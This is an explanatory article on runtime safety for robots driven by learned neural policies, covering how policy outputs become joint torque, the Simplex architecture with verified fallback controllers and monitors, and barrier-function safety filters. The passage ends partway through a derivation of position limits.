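# Simplex architecture and runtime safety shields for learned robot controllers with direct access to motor torque

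## How a learned policy's output becomes joint torque

A runtime safety shield is any layer of software or electronics that blocks, replaces or corrects a robot controller's unsafe commands while the robot is operating. The Simplex architecture is one such design, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a more capable, unverified one brings the robot close to danger. Both matter for robots controlled by a learned policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings to joint commands. Engineers train most walking policies in simulation by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network over millions of steps toward actions that earn a higher numerical reward. These policies let robots walk, run and recover from a shove, but no one can yet prove that such a policy is safe in every state. The damage a wrong output can do depends largely on what lies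 between the network and the joint.

### One command, from network to motor

On the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints, the control system in *SENTINEL* (2025) has two loops. The policy runs at 50 Hz, so every 20 milliseconds it produces a new target angle for each joint. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller, running at 200 Hz, turns each target into a torque:

τ = Kp (q_target − q) − Kd q̇

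q is the measured joint angle and q̇ is the joint's velocity. Engineers usually fix the gains, Kp and Kd, in advance for each joint. The Kp term acts like a spring pulling the joint toward its target, and the Kd term acts like a damper resisting motion. The target stays constant between two policy outputs, and in that time the PD controller recomputes the torque four times from new measurements.

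The policy usually runs at 30 to 100 Hz and the PD controller at 500 to 2,000 Hz, according to *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots* (Kim, Berseth and colleagues, 2023). The gap is much wider in the robot bicycle from *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which pairs a 50 Hz policy with an 8,000 Hz PD loop. PD loops in motor firmware run at thousands to tens of thousands of hertz, according to an engineering talk by the robot maker Humanoid. Boston Dynamics controls its whole Atlas humanoid with a policy that runs at 30 Hz, the low end of the usual range.

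The drive, the electronics that feed the motor, converts the torque command into current. The Lamarr Institute's *Action Space Design* (2025) describes how electric actuators typically do this through a separate, fast current loop. The conversion is imperfect. For example, the drives on TOCABI, the 100 kg biped that Kim and colleagues used, control current rather than torque, so the torque at the joint depends on a motor constant that the simulation can only approximate. During training, the team varied that constant by up to 10% and the mechanical delay between 2 and 6 milliseconds.

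The last limit on joint torque is the motor, which can hold its full torque only up to a certain speed. *Booster Lab* (2026) reports measurements of this torque-speed curve for the Booster T1 humanoid and uses the knee of the curve, where the available torque starts to fall, as the limit for each joint. For forward and backward swing at the hip (hip pitch), the knee is at 45 Nm and 16.76 rad/s, or about 750 watts. A controller's actuator authority is how much torque, speed and power it can command. Larger robots offer far more torque. Fourier's *GR-3 Robot Specs* list 366 Nm at the hip pitch and knee joints of its GR-3 humanoid.

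Some developers have moved learning further down this chain. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes one network that produces joint targets at 200 Hz and a second network, with 10 million parameters, that tracks them and sends actuator commands at 1,000 Hz. The second network does work that a hand-written tracking controller does in other systems.

### Position and torque interfaces

A policy has a position interface if it outputs target angles for a PD controller, and a torque interface if it outputs the torque itself. Wheels are an exception. The robot bicycle's rear wheel takes a target speed, because the angle of a rolling wheel grows without bound. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) describes position control as the dominant interface for learned manipulation, and *GaitSpan* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking and running, calls the PD conversion "common practice in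 humanoid RL".

Policies that output torque directly are rarer, but they work on real robots. In *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed the PD controller from a Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, and ran the policy at 200 Hz. Their software multiplies each network output by 10 to get a torque in newton metres, then clamps the result to ±33 Nm. Kim and colleagues used a torque policy to make the much heavier TOCABI walk at 250, 125 and 62.5 Hz, so direct torque control does not require a kilohertz loop. In *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) extended the approach to a simulated Unitree B1, whose motors reach roughly ±140 Nm.

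The two interfaces are closer than they look. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, argue that the effective output of a position policy is the torque that the PD law computes from it, since the policy learned with that law in the loop. Their Unitree H1 humanoid accepts only position commands. To apply a torque τ of their own choosing, they solved the PD law for the target:

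q_target = q + (τ + Kd q̇) / Kp

When the robot's PD controller processes this target, the terms cancel and the joint receives τ. Position commands can therefore produce any torque that the later stages allow.

### A target angle is not a torque limit

If a joint is at rest with Kp = 900 Nm/rad and its target jumps by 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees), the PD law commands 900 × 0.2 = 180 Nm, even if the new target is well inside the joint's permitted range. On Fourier's GR-3, that is half the torque limit at the knee, more than the 140.4 Nm limit for sideways motion at the hip, and three times the 59.4 Nm limit at the ankle. With Kp = 20, the gain Chen and colleagues used in their comparison position policy, the same jump commands 4 Nm.

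Designers can scale the policy's output to each joint's torque limit. In *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026), each unit of output on a Unitree G1 moves the target by 0.25 × τ_max / Kp away from a default pose, where τ_max is the joint's maximum torque. For a joint resting at that pose, an output of 1 produces a quarter of the maximum torque. This relation holds only near the default pose and for modest outputs. If a collision or stumble has pushed the joint elsewhere, the spring term grows with the whole distance to the target. The controller in *HumanoidNDM* (2026) bounds the torque by clipping the PD torque to the hardware limits as a last step.

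The gains also determine how much the policy's ordinary errors disturb the joint. *Tune to Learn* proves, for a single mass under PD control, that if the policy's targets carry independent random errors of variance σ², the variance of the joint's position error settles at σ²Kp / (2Kd). Higher stiffness turns each error into a larger force on the joint, while damping dissipates the energy. Low gains do not guarantee a gentle robot, because the policy can compensate by moving its targets further. In the same paper, an arm whose policy had learned to hold a pose on soft gains resisted a push about five times more strongly than one whose policy had learned to yield on stiff gains, even though its controller had 1/32 of the stiffness. Whether a position interface makes a policy safer overall is disputed.

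### Three meanings of "uncapped"

Strictly, a controller has uncapped authority when only the physical capacity of the motor and drive limits it. In practice, people call authority uncapped when any one of three protections is missing.

Direct access to motor torque can mean that no software clamp limits the torque. Whether the torque is clamped may differ between training and deployment. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot-arm policy that was trained without torque clamping, because saturation interfered with learning, and was subject to torque limits only on the real arm. Chen and colleagues clamped the torque in both training and deployment.

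Direct access to motor torque can mean that the drive lets the computer command any current up to the motor's peak. A manufacturer can instead configure the drive to cap the current at a lower value, whatever the computer commands.

Direct access to motor torque can also mean that the robot has no certified stop function. Engineers build and assess such a function to a functional-safety standard, and it monitors the robot and halts it when, for instance, a joint moves too fast.

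These protections do not substitute for one another. A software clamp works only while the program that contains it works. No torque limit restricts speed or position, since even a modest torque will drive a free joint into its end stop if it lasts long enough. A speed limit still permits full torque on a joint that is pressing against something and not moving. Engineers therefore define a safety envelope with limits on joint position, velocity and torque, and on distance to obstacles. For the GR-3's left knee, Fourier gives a range of 0 to 2.36 rad, a maximum speed of 6.49 rad/s and the 366 Nm already mentioned.

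### Why a policy resists verification

Verifying a policy means proving that its outputs keep the robot inside the envelope from every state in which it might operate. The size of the network is one obstacle. The A1 policy of Chen and colleagues is small by current standards, with 48 inputs, three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and 12 outputs. It still has about 191,000 adjustable parameters, none of which has a meaning that an engineer could check separately. Exhaustive testing is also impractical, because trying ten values for each of the 48 inputs would take 10^48 cases. Figure reports that its 10-million-parameter network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. That much code would be hard to verify, but people can read it and test it piece by piece.

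Bounding the network's outputs would not be enough to ensure safety, which also depends on how the robot's body and the ground respond. Muraccioli and colleagues found that the mass in the official model of their H1 differed from the real robot's by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of its weight. Components that work well separately can also fail when combined. In the hardware trials of *Tune to Learn*, a robot arm with stiff, heavily damped gains often broke into rapid oscillation, but only with the policy in the loop. The PD controller was stable under smooth commands. Across all the gains tested, such failures affected 21.8% of trials with the policy running at 100 Hz and 5.0% at 10 Hz.

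A learned policy can also fail in states unlike its training data. Muraccioli and colleagues took a publicly available reaching policy for the Kinova Gen3, a seven-jointed arm, and started it from the manufacturer's default pose instead of the pose used in training. The policy drove a joint past its limit, and the arm's built-in protection shut the arm down. Nothing was broken or under attack, and any user might have chosen that starting pose, so ordinary use can put a policy in an unfamiliar state. The policy had been trained without safety constraints, so the case is not evidence about policies that learn to respect limits.

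Computing time is a further difficulty. In *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025), one pass through the network takes 3.2 milliseconds of a 20-millisecond cycle. That leaves a comfortable margin, but a proof must cover the worst case, which may be much longer than the typical one on a processor that also handles other jobs. Sensor data can also be late. The robotics developer Menlo found that readings from its humanoid's hip motors were 6 to 9 milliseconds old by the time the ankle motors had reported. When Kim and colleagues tested walking policies in simulation under 4,870 random variations of the robot's physical parameters, delay was the dominant factor in the falls with both the position and torque interfaces.

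### Milliseconds, and three kinds of harm

Mistakes at joint level leave little time for correction. If the 180 Nm command above acts on a limb with a moment of inertia of 1 kg·m², then, ignoring damping and gravity, the joint is turning at about 3.4 rad/s by the policy's next output 20 milliseconds later, and a point half a metre from the joint is moving at 1.7 m/s. A person with a hand on an emergency stop would need perhaps ten times as long to react. Torque can surge even when the policy makes no mistake. When TOCABI, running a position policy, stepped on an unexpected box one centimetre high, the tracking error grew, the PD controller raised the ankle torque abruptly, and the robot lost its balance.

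The harm can be to people, when a limb strikes someone or a robot topples onto them; to the robot, when gears strip, motors overheat or joints are forced past their stops; or to the task, when the robot drops its load or halts. Preventing one kind of harm can cause another. The Kinova's shutdown protected the arm but ended the task, which is acceptable for a machine bolted to a table. A biped that loses power in mid-step falls over and may damage itself or injure anyone nearby. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that key safety standards lag behind technical advances.

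Engineers try to contain these harms in four ways. A Simplex system lets the policy control the robot until it nears the edge of its recoverable region, the states from which a verified fallback controller provably keeps it safe, and then switches to that controller. A safety filter changes each command as little as possible to keep the robot within a set of safe states, often using a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that prevents the robot's state from leaving that set. A third approach puts fixed limits and certified stop functions in the motor drives, where the policy cannot change them. The fourth gives the policy full access to the motors and relies on training to make it respect the limits. A robot can combine these approaches. Muraccioli and colleagues used a filter on the H1 to correct the commands of a policy already trained under joint-position and torque limits.

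## Switching to a verified controller: the Simplex architecture

Simplex began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) shows why industry needed it too, describing a plant whose research department had found a way to raise its yield. The plant never adopted it, because the last change to the control code had taken the whole process down and the line manager would not risk another. Redundant computers would not have helped, because copies of one program share its bugs. A system that takes a majority vote also has an "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the new software, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new software brings the system down.

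The alternative was to let the new software control the plant while trusted software monitored the plant's physical state and took over if that state became dangerous. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control program, inserting any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes the basic structure for general control systems and applies it to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

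Learned policies bring the same problem back, since every round of training produces a new controller that no one has verified.

### The argument for a simple core

Lui Sha, by then at the University of Illinois, gave the general argument in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It starts from a model of software reliability, which Foo, in lecture slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, sets out. The probability that a program runs for a given time without failing is

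R = e^(−C/E)

where C is its logical complexity, roughly the number of cases someone must check, and E is the effort spent on developing it. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single program has a reliability of 0.905. If the team splits into three groups that each write their own version, every version gets a third of the effort and its reliability falls to 0.741. A majority vote among the three is right with probability 0.833, which is worse than the single program. But if a perfect test can pick out a correct answer whenever any of the three versions produces one, the reliability rises to 0.983. Both calculations assume that the versions fail independently, and Sha accepts that independent faults and perfect tests are hard to achieve in practice. The model still shows why he looked for safety in a simple, dependable component and not in diversity for its own sake.

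A verified backup is easy to build for sorting a list. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, supposes that engineers have verified bubble sort, which is slow, but cannot verify a faster and more complicated program. They run the fast program first, restricted so that it can only reorder the items. A verified routine then checks in one pass that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be correct even if a person did the fast sorting.

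No such check is possible for a robot, because there is usually no way to tell whether a particular torque was right. Sha instead checks the state that the command leads to. The monitor rejects any command that might make the system unstable and gives every other command "the benefit of doubt". A poor command does no lasting harm as long as the fallback controller can still recover from its result.

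Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. Boeing developed the normal controller specifically for the 777 and based the secondary one on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable. A new robot's fallback controller lacks the long service record of the 747's control laws, so it depends much more heavily on proof.

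This argument is attractive for learned control because nobody has to verify the neural network. Engineers verify a small fallback controller and a small monitor, and can then retrain or replace the policy without repeating the proof. The policy's commands reach the motors unchanged when the robot is away from the edge of the recoverable region. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes Simplex as a way of combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. More recently, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large, general-purpose neural networks.

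### Deriving the switching rule

A Simplex system has an advanced controller (here, the learned policy), a fallback controller, and a monitor that checks the state at regular intervals and selects which controller's command goes to the motors.

The robot's safety envelope defines a set of admissible states. The monitor has to act before the robot leaves the recoverable region, which is smaller than this set. Foo compares waiting until the robot reaches the edge of the admissible set to braking a car only when it hits a wall.

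The classical way to find this region uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and falls for as long as the fallback is in control. Let x be a list of the robot's joint angles and velocities, measured as deviations from a chosen resting state. Near that state, the robot under a linear fallback controller approximately obeys

ẋ = Ax

where the matrix A combines the robot's dynamics with the fallback's gains. If the fallback is stable, engineers can choose any positive definite matrix Q (one for which x'Qx is positive unless x is zero) and solve

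A'P + PA = −Q

for a matrix P that is also positive definite. The Lyapunov function is V(x) = x'Px, and its rate of change is

dV/dt = x'(A'P + PA)x = −x'Qx

which is negative everywhere except at rest. The states with x'Px < 1 form an ellipsoid. Once the fallback is in control, a state inside the ellipsoid cannot leave it, since V would have to rise.

The ellipsoid must also fit within the robot's limits. If each limit has the form a'x ≤ 1, the largest value of a'x on the ellipsoid is √(a'P⁻¹a), so the ellipsoid stays within the limit when a'P⁻¹a ≤ 1. Sha's method searches for the largest ellipsoid that satisfies all the limits, using linear matrix inequalities, which standard solvers handle well.

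Real robots are nonlinear because the torque from gravity on a limb varies with the sine of its angle, and motors can produce only so much torque. Engineers therefore have to show that the ellipsoid lies inside the fallback's region of attraction, the set of states from which the nonlinear system returns to rest. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct method for constructing a trusted fallback and monitor for nonlinear systems, and that this has held back the use of Simplex.

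With the ellipsoid in hand, the monitor follows a short procedure:

1. While the policy is in control, predict the state x̂ that its latest command will produce by the next check.
2. If x̂'Px̂ < 1, send the command to the motors. Otherwise, switch to the fallback.
3. Return control to the policy once x'Px < c, where c is a threshold well below 1.

The prediction is necessary because a single strong command could move the robot from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state before the next check. The lower threshold for returning control keeps the system from switching rapidly back and forth between the two controllers at the boundary.

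The safety proof is by induction. The robot starts inside the ellipsoid. At each step, either the monitor has confirmed that the policy's command keeps the robot inside, or the fallback is in control and V is falling. The robot is therefore still inside at the next step, and by induction at every later step. The proof holds for any policy, regardless of how it was trained or whether an attacker has tampered with it.

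### How motor authority shrinks the usable range

A single joint shows what uncapped authority costs. Suppose the joint is moving toward its position limit at v = 4 rad/s, and the fallback can brake at b = 40 rad/s². Stopping takes v²/2b = 0.2 rad, so at this speed the recoverable region ends 0.2 rad before the limit. The monitor has to act earlier than that. If δ = 5 ms pass between the measurement and the start of braking, the policy may spend that time accelerating the joint toward the limit at some rate a. The joint travels vδ + ½aδ² during the delay and reaches a speed of v + aδ, so the total distance it needs is

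d = vδ + ½aδ² + (v + aδ)²/2b

If the policy can accelerate the joint at 40 rad/s², the speed rises to 4.2 rad/s and the joint needs 0.0205 + 0.2205 = 0.241 rad to stop. If it can accelerate the joint at 160 rad/s², the speed rises to 4.8 rad/s and the joint needs 0.022 + 0.288 = 0.310 rad. Most of the difference comes from braking, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

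The penalty rises steeply with delay. The last row of this table includes an added 9 ms, the longest sensor lag Menlo found on its humanoid.

| Delay before braking starts | Distance needed if the policy can accelerate at 40 rad/s² | Distance needed if the policy can accelerate at 160 rad/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.200 rad | 0.200 rad |
| 5 ms | 0.241 rad | 0.310 rad |
| 14 ms | 0.320 rad | 0.558 rad |

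At this speed, a margin of 0.310 rad would take up 13% of the GR-3 knee's range, and a margin of 0.558 rad would take up 24%.

The usable range shrinks because the policy can accelerate the joint harder than engineers have verified the fallback can brake it, not simply because the motors are strong. If the fallback could also brake at 160 rad/s², the joint would need only 0.094 rad to stop, including the 5 ms delay. Some gap is hard to avoid, since the verified braking rate has to hold with the heaviest load, with gravity pulling the limb toward its limit and with the motor at its weakest. A torque cap in the drive would narrow the gap by lowering the acceleration a for every possible policy output.

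The monitor can also let the policy use more of the joint's range by basing its prediction on the actual command instead of the worst possible one. If the policy is already braking at 40 rad/s² and keeps doing so through the 5 ms delay, the joint needs only 0.200 rad to stop. A policy that slows down early enough can therefore work closer to the limit than the table shows.

### Conditions for the proof

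Sha says engineers must verify that the architecture prevents faults in the complex software from corrupting the simple component or the switching software, and that the simple component runs on time. In the 1995 design, the untrusted software ran in its own address space, so it could not overwrite the trusted software's memory, and it communicated with the outside world only through the safety controller. One way to protect the timing was to give the safety controller a higher priority on the processor, so that an endless loop in the untrusted software could not keep it from running. A robot lacks both protections if it runs its policy and its monitor as two ordinary programs on one computer and each can write to the motors.

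The monitor also needs an accurate estimate of the robot's state. Crenshaw found that model cars tracked by a camera system in a laboratory were colliding with one another. Part of the remedy was to report a confidence level for each car's position, so that other software could stop a car whose location was uncertain. Stopping is safe for a car on a laboratory floor, but a robot without a reliable estimate of its own tilt may have no equally simple option.

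Finally, the model has to be accurate. In the joint example, suppose the motor delivers 10% less braking than expected, 36 rad/s² instead of 40. The joint now needs 0.342 rad to stop, so a monitor that switches at 0.310 rad will let it overrun the limit by almost 2 degrees. Errors of this size are common. Examples include the uncertain motor constant of Kim and colleagues' biped and the wrong mass in the H1's official model.

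Damage can also make a good model wrong. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) give the example of a cart that balances a pendulum and has a damaged wheel. The extra friction changes the dynamics, so the safe region computed for the undamaged cart may no longer be valid. Their design continuously estimates how far the system's motion departs from the model. It also switches to a more robust fallback controller when this estimate passes a threshold, even if the state is well inside the safe region. The proof requires known bounds on the disturbance and a minimum time between failures. It also assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, so it doesn't cover a robot that has lost a motor.

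### A neural network and its monitor on one chip

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system built around a Furuta pendulum. A motor turns a horizontal arm with a rod swinging freely from its end, and the controller has to keep the rod upright by moving the arm. The dynamics are fast, and cutting the power would let the rod fall, so the fallback controller has to balance it too.

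Their advanced controller is a neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation with an evolutionary algorithm. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, divides a single chip into two isolated virtual machines. The first runs Linux and the neural network. The second runs a small real-time operating system with the fallback and the monitor, and only this machine has access to the sensors and motor. The network receives the state through one channel and returns its command through another, so it can influence the motor only if the second machine forwards the command. On most robots, by contrast, the program that runs the policy also sends commands to the drives.

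The monitor runs every 2 ms and the control task every 4 ms. The monitor computes x'Px from the two angles and two angular velocities, and switches to the fallback if it reaches 1. It also checks whether the network has delivered a new command on time. The network regains control once x'Px falls below 0.1, a threshold the team chose by experiment. With four state variables, the states below that threshold take up only 1% of the volume of the ellipsoid x'Px < 1, so the fallback has to bring the pendulum close to equilibrium before the network can resume.

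Over 10,000 samples, computing x'Px never took more than 0.4 microseconds. The round trip between the protected side and the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, which at worst left 0.02 ms of the 4 ms control period. But 10,000 control periods last only 40 seconds, so a longer run could well produce a slower trip. If a command is missing, the monitor treats it as a fault and switches to the fallback. Safety therefore depends only on the timing of the small protected tasks, although a slow network reduces performance.

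The experiment is weaker as evidence for the switching rule. Nesti and colleagues check only the current state, although they note that a guarantee requires checking the predicted next state. They give three reasons: time and memory were tight, the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true region of attraction, and the pendulum never jumped out of the true region in extensive experiments. They also sampled the boundary of the ellipsoid in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the fallback failed. These tests make the omission reasonable for this pendulum, but safety then depends on an unmeasured margin instead of a proof. The margin would have to be larger on a joint with more torque, where a single bad command can change the state more in 4 ms. The published trace shows one push, after which the network was losing control of the pendulum and the fallback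 recovered it. The paper does not report the number of trials.

Much of the method would also be hard to apply to a walking robot. A humanoid with 29 joints has 70 state variables, counting its body's position, orientation and velocities. Evaluating x'Px would still take only a few thousand multiplications, but testing the ellipsoid's boundary on a grid, as the team did in four dimensions, would be impractical. Even for their second robot, a four-wheeled rover, they replaced the ellipsoid with zones based on the distance to obstacles. They also ran a stripped-down Linux on the rover's protected side, partly because it needed drivers for the camera and laser scanner, and that is much more code to trust than the pendulum's small operating system.

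### Calculating the region while the robot runs

An ellipsoid fits most recoverable regions poorly. In the joint example, the true boundary follows the curve v²/2b, and an ellipse inside it leaves out many states from which the fallback could recover. The monitor therefore switches too early, which restricts the policy to a smaller range of states without improving safety.

Reachability analysis gives a less conservative test. It calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach from a given starting point, allowing for uncertainty in the model and the measurements. In 2014 Stanley Bak and three co-authors, including Sha, proposed running this calculation in real time. The monitor still uses the ellipsoid, which engineers have already proved safe, as the destination. When a predicted state falls outside it, the monitor calculates the paths the robot could take from that state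 under the fallback. If every path reaches the ellipsoid without breaking a limit, the policy can stay in control.

The extended version, *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), applies this to an inverted pendulum with limited motor force. The monitor could verify a region more than twice as large as with the earlier approach. The calculation also ran on ARM processors and Atmel AVR microcontrollers, which are far less powerful than a robot's main computer.

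The drawback is that safety now depends on a substantial calculation with a deadline. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, explain why the deadline is hard to guarantee for nonlinear systems. Each step of the calculation has to enclose a curved set of states in a simpler shape, which adds states the system could never reach, and the excess grows with each step. Methods that keep the enclosure tight need more computing time, so engineers usually run them offline. If the result is late, the monitor has to assume that continuing is unsafe and switch to the verified controller.

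### Doing without a verified fallback

Mehmood and colleagues instead relax the requirement that the fallback controller be verified in advance. In their Black-Box Simplex Architecture, the fallback can be any controller, including a second neural network, and it can make mistakes. The architecture keeps the robot safe by checking each recovery plan before the robot depends on it.

At every step, the policy proposes one command, and the fallback adds further commands meant to bring the system to safety, forming a plan. For the joint in the earlier example, the plan could be the policy's command, then full braking, then holding still. The monitor simulates the whole plan and accepts it only if every state along the way is admissible and the last command remains safe when repeated forever. If the plan is accepted, the monitor stores it and executes the first command, which is the policy's.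 If the monitor rejects the plan or runs out of time, it executes the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

The proof is again by induction: the system starts with a stored safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the policy's command reaches the motors at every step if three conditions hold: the policy always proposes commands from which recovery is possible, the fallback always finds a safe plan where one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. This guarantee against unnecessary intervention requires more than the safety guarantee, which holds however badly both controllers behave.

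In one simulation of the design, 12 robots crossed a circle toward the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed command 10 times, and every robot arrived. No two came closer than 1.724 units, and the required minimum was 1.7. In another simulation, 15 F-16 aircraft flew toward a common centre, with neural networks as the fallback. The original collision-avoidance system let two of them collide. With the monitor, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet, and the required minimum was 1,500. These thin margins show that the monitor intervened no more than it had to. They also depend on accurate prediction, which was easier in the aircraft test because the monitor's model and the simulated aircraft followed the same equations.

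With seven robots and 28 state variables, checking a plan on a laptop took only about 1.5 ms when the measurements were uncertain and 2 ms when the motion was uncertain. Those robots had linear dynamics, for which reachability is fast to compute, but a legged robot's dynamics are nonlinear and change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground.

Stored plans have a further weakness for a robot that balances: they are fixed lists of commands, so they do not correct for errors as the robot moves. In the test with uncertain measurements, the set of positions each robot might occupy widened at every step. That is tolerable for a robot gliding across a floor, but in an upright pendulum small errors grow exponentially, and no fixed list of commands would hold it up for long. The plan would need to end by handing over to a stabilising feedback controller. Mehmood and colleagues mention this possibility,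 but it would require part of the verification they had set out to avoid.

### Several fallback controllers

Jäger and colleagues use two verified fallback controllers and do the slow reachability calculations in advance. Their robot is a wheeled delivery vehicle that has to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. They chose the two fallbacks from 24 settings of a standard path-following controller. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner. For each, they divided the possible lateral and heading errors into small cells and used reachability analysis to prove which cells lead safely back to the path. The analysis took about 100 minutes per setting on a laptop.

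How well a fallback recovers depends on how sharply the path bends, so the team computed a separate region for each range of curvature. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and intersects the regions for the curvatures the robot could meet during a recovery. The monitor accepts a policy command if at least one fallback could recover from the command's predicted result. During a recovery, the monitor can switch from the slower fallback to the faster one.

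This decision takes much less computation than reachability at run time. Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the average time was 0.028 ms and the longest was 4.13 ms. The team says the gap between them, a factor of almost 150, needs further investigation. A 4.13 ms decision is harmless in this robot's 50 ms control period, but it would overrun the 4 ms control period of Nesti and colleagues' pendulum.

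The gain in range was small. In simulation, the robot was on average 0.439 metres from the path when the monitor took control from the advanced controller, compared with 0.406 metres with only the slower fallback and 0.392 metres with only the faster one.

For robots with strong motors, the hardware tests matter more than the simulations because they show how the next-state check performs when the model is incomplete. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, checking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within 1 metre in all 4,000 runs, even though Jäger and colleagues reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds in each. On the real robot, the same check failed in every configuration, and the largest deviations ranged from 5.4 to 11.4 metres. Checking 10 steps ahead kept the robot within the limit with either fallback alone, but with both available,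 the robot exceeded it in 3 of 43 interventions. These failures occurred when the monitor switched to the faster fallback during a recovery. Only the 15-step check kept the robot within the limit in every configuration, with a largest deviation below 0.69 metres.

The team then used a 12-step check to protect a neural network that had learned to steer by imitating a human operator. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and the fallbacks took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the monitor could protect a learned controller while leaving it to do most of the driving.

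The longer prediction works as a safety margin, but it makes the monitor switch earlier, which loses some of the range that the second fallback was meant to provide. The team found the prediction length by trial. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits to the offline analysis, so that the required length would follow from the proof.

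## Correcting each command with a safety filter

A Simplex monitor either sends a policy's command to the motors unchanged or discards it and gives the robot to the fallback controller. A safety filter can also alter the command. It takes the robot's state and the policy's command, and outputs the closest command that keeps the robot inside its safety envelope. If the policy commands slightly too much torque at one knee, the filter can reduce that torque and leave the rest of the motion almost unchanged.

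Like Simplex, a filter provides a guarantee that does not depend on the controller, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). A filter interferes less than Simplex and needs no complete fallback controller, but it does need a set of states from which a safe command always exists. Finding that set can be just as hard as designing a fallback controller.

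*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) tests the claim that a safety filter can work independently of the controller. It uses one filter on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, to correct unsafe commands from learned controllers, model-based controllers and human operators, including an operator who was trying to hit obstacles.

Engineers can also change the limits without retraining. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a Unitree G1 that operates wall-mounted switches under the control of a person in a virtual-reality headset. The robot must touch one switch and stay at least 5 cm from its neighbour. The team rebuilds these constraints from the robot's head camera each time it stands in a new position, and the operator's choice of target determines which switch is off limits. A policy that had learned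 to avoid one switch would need retraining to avoid a different one.

### Limiting a joint's speed

Many filters rely on a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −λh

where λ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as h approaches zero, and at the edge h may not fall at all. If h starts at h(0), it can never be less than h(0)e^(−λt), so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. If a shove pushes the robot out of the set, h becomes negative and the same condition forces it to rise again.

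For a speed limit q̇_max, the barrier function is the remaining gap, h = q̇_max − q̇. Its rate of change is −q̈, so the condition becomes

q̈ ≤ λ(q̇_max − q̇)

Suppose the speed limit is 5 rad/s, the joint is turning at 4.5 rad/s and λ is 20 per second. The joint may then accelerate at no more than 20 × (5 − 4.5) = 10 rad/s². At 4.9 rad/s the maximum acceleration falls to 2 rad/s², and at 5 rad/s it is zero. If the joint reaches 5.2 rad/s, it must slow down at 4 rad/s² or more.

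A policy that always accelerates as hard as the filter allows will approach the limit exponentially, closing about 63% of the gap every 1/λ seconds, or 50 ms here. A larger λ lets the policy use strong accelerations closer to the limit and reduces the effect of model errors. Muraccioli and colleagues prove that if the joint's true acceleration differs from the filter's prediction by at most δ, its speed can exceed the limit by at most δ/λ. With λ = 20 and an error of at most 10 rad/s², the speed can exceed the limit by at most 0.5 rad/s. Engineers can allow for this by setting the filter's limit below the real one.

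### Limiting a joint's position

The same method does not work directly for a position limit. If h = q_max − q, then ḣ = −q̇, which contains no acceleration. Torque changes a joint's acceleration at once but its speed only over time, so the filter's choice of torque has no immediate effect on ḣ. The filter therefore has to use the second derivative of h.

Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, describe a standard construction in two steps. The first step makes the permitted speed proportional to the distance left:

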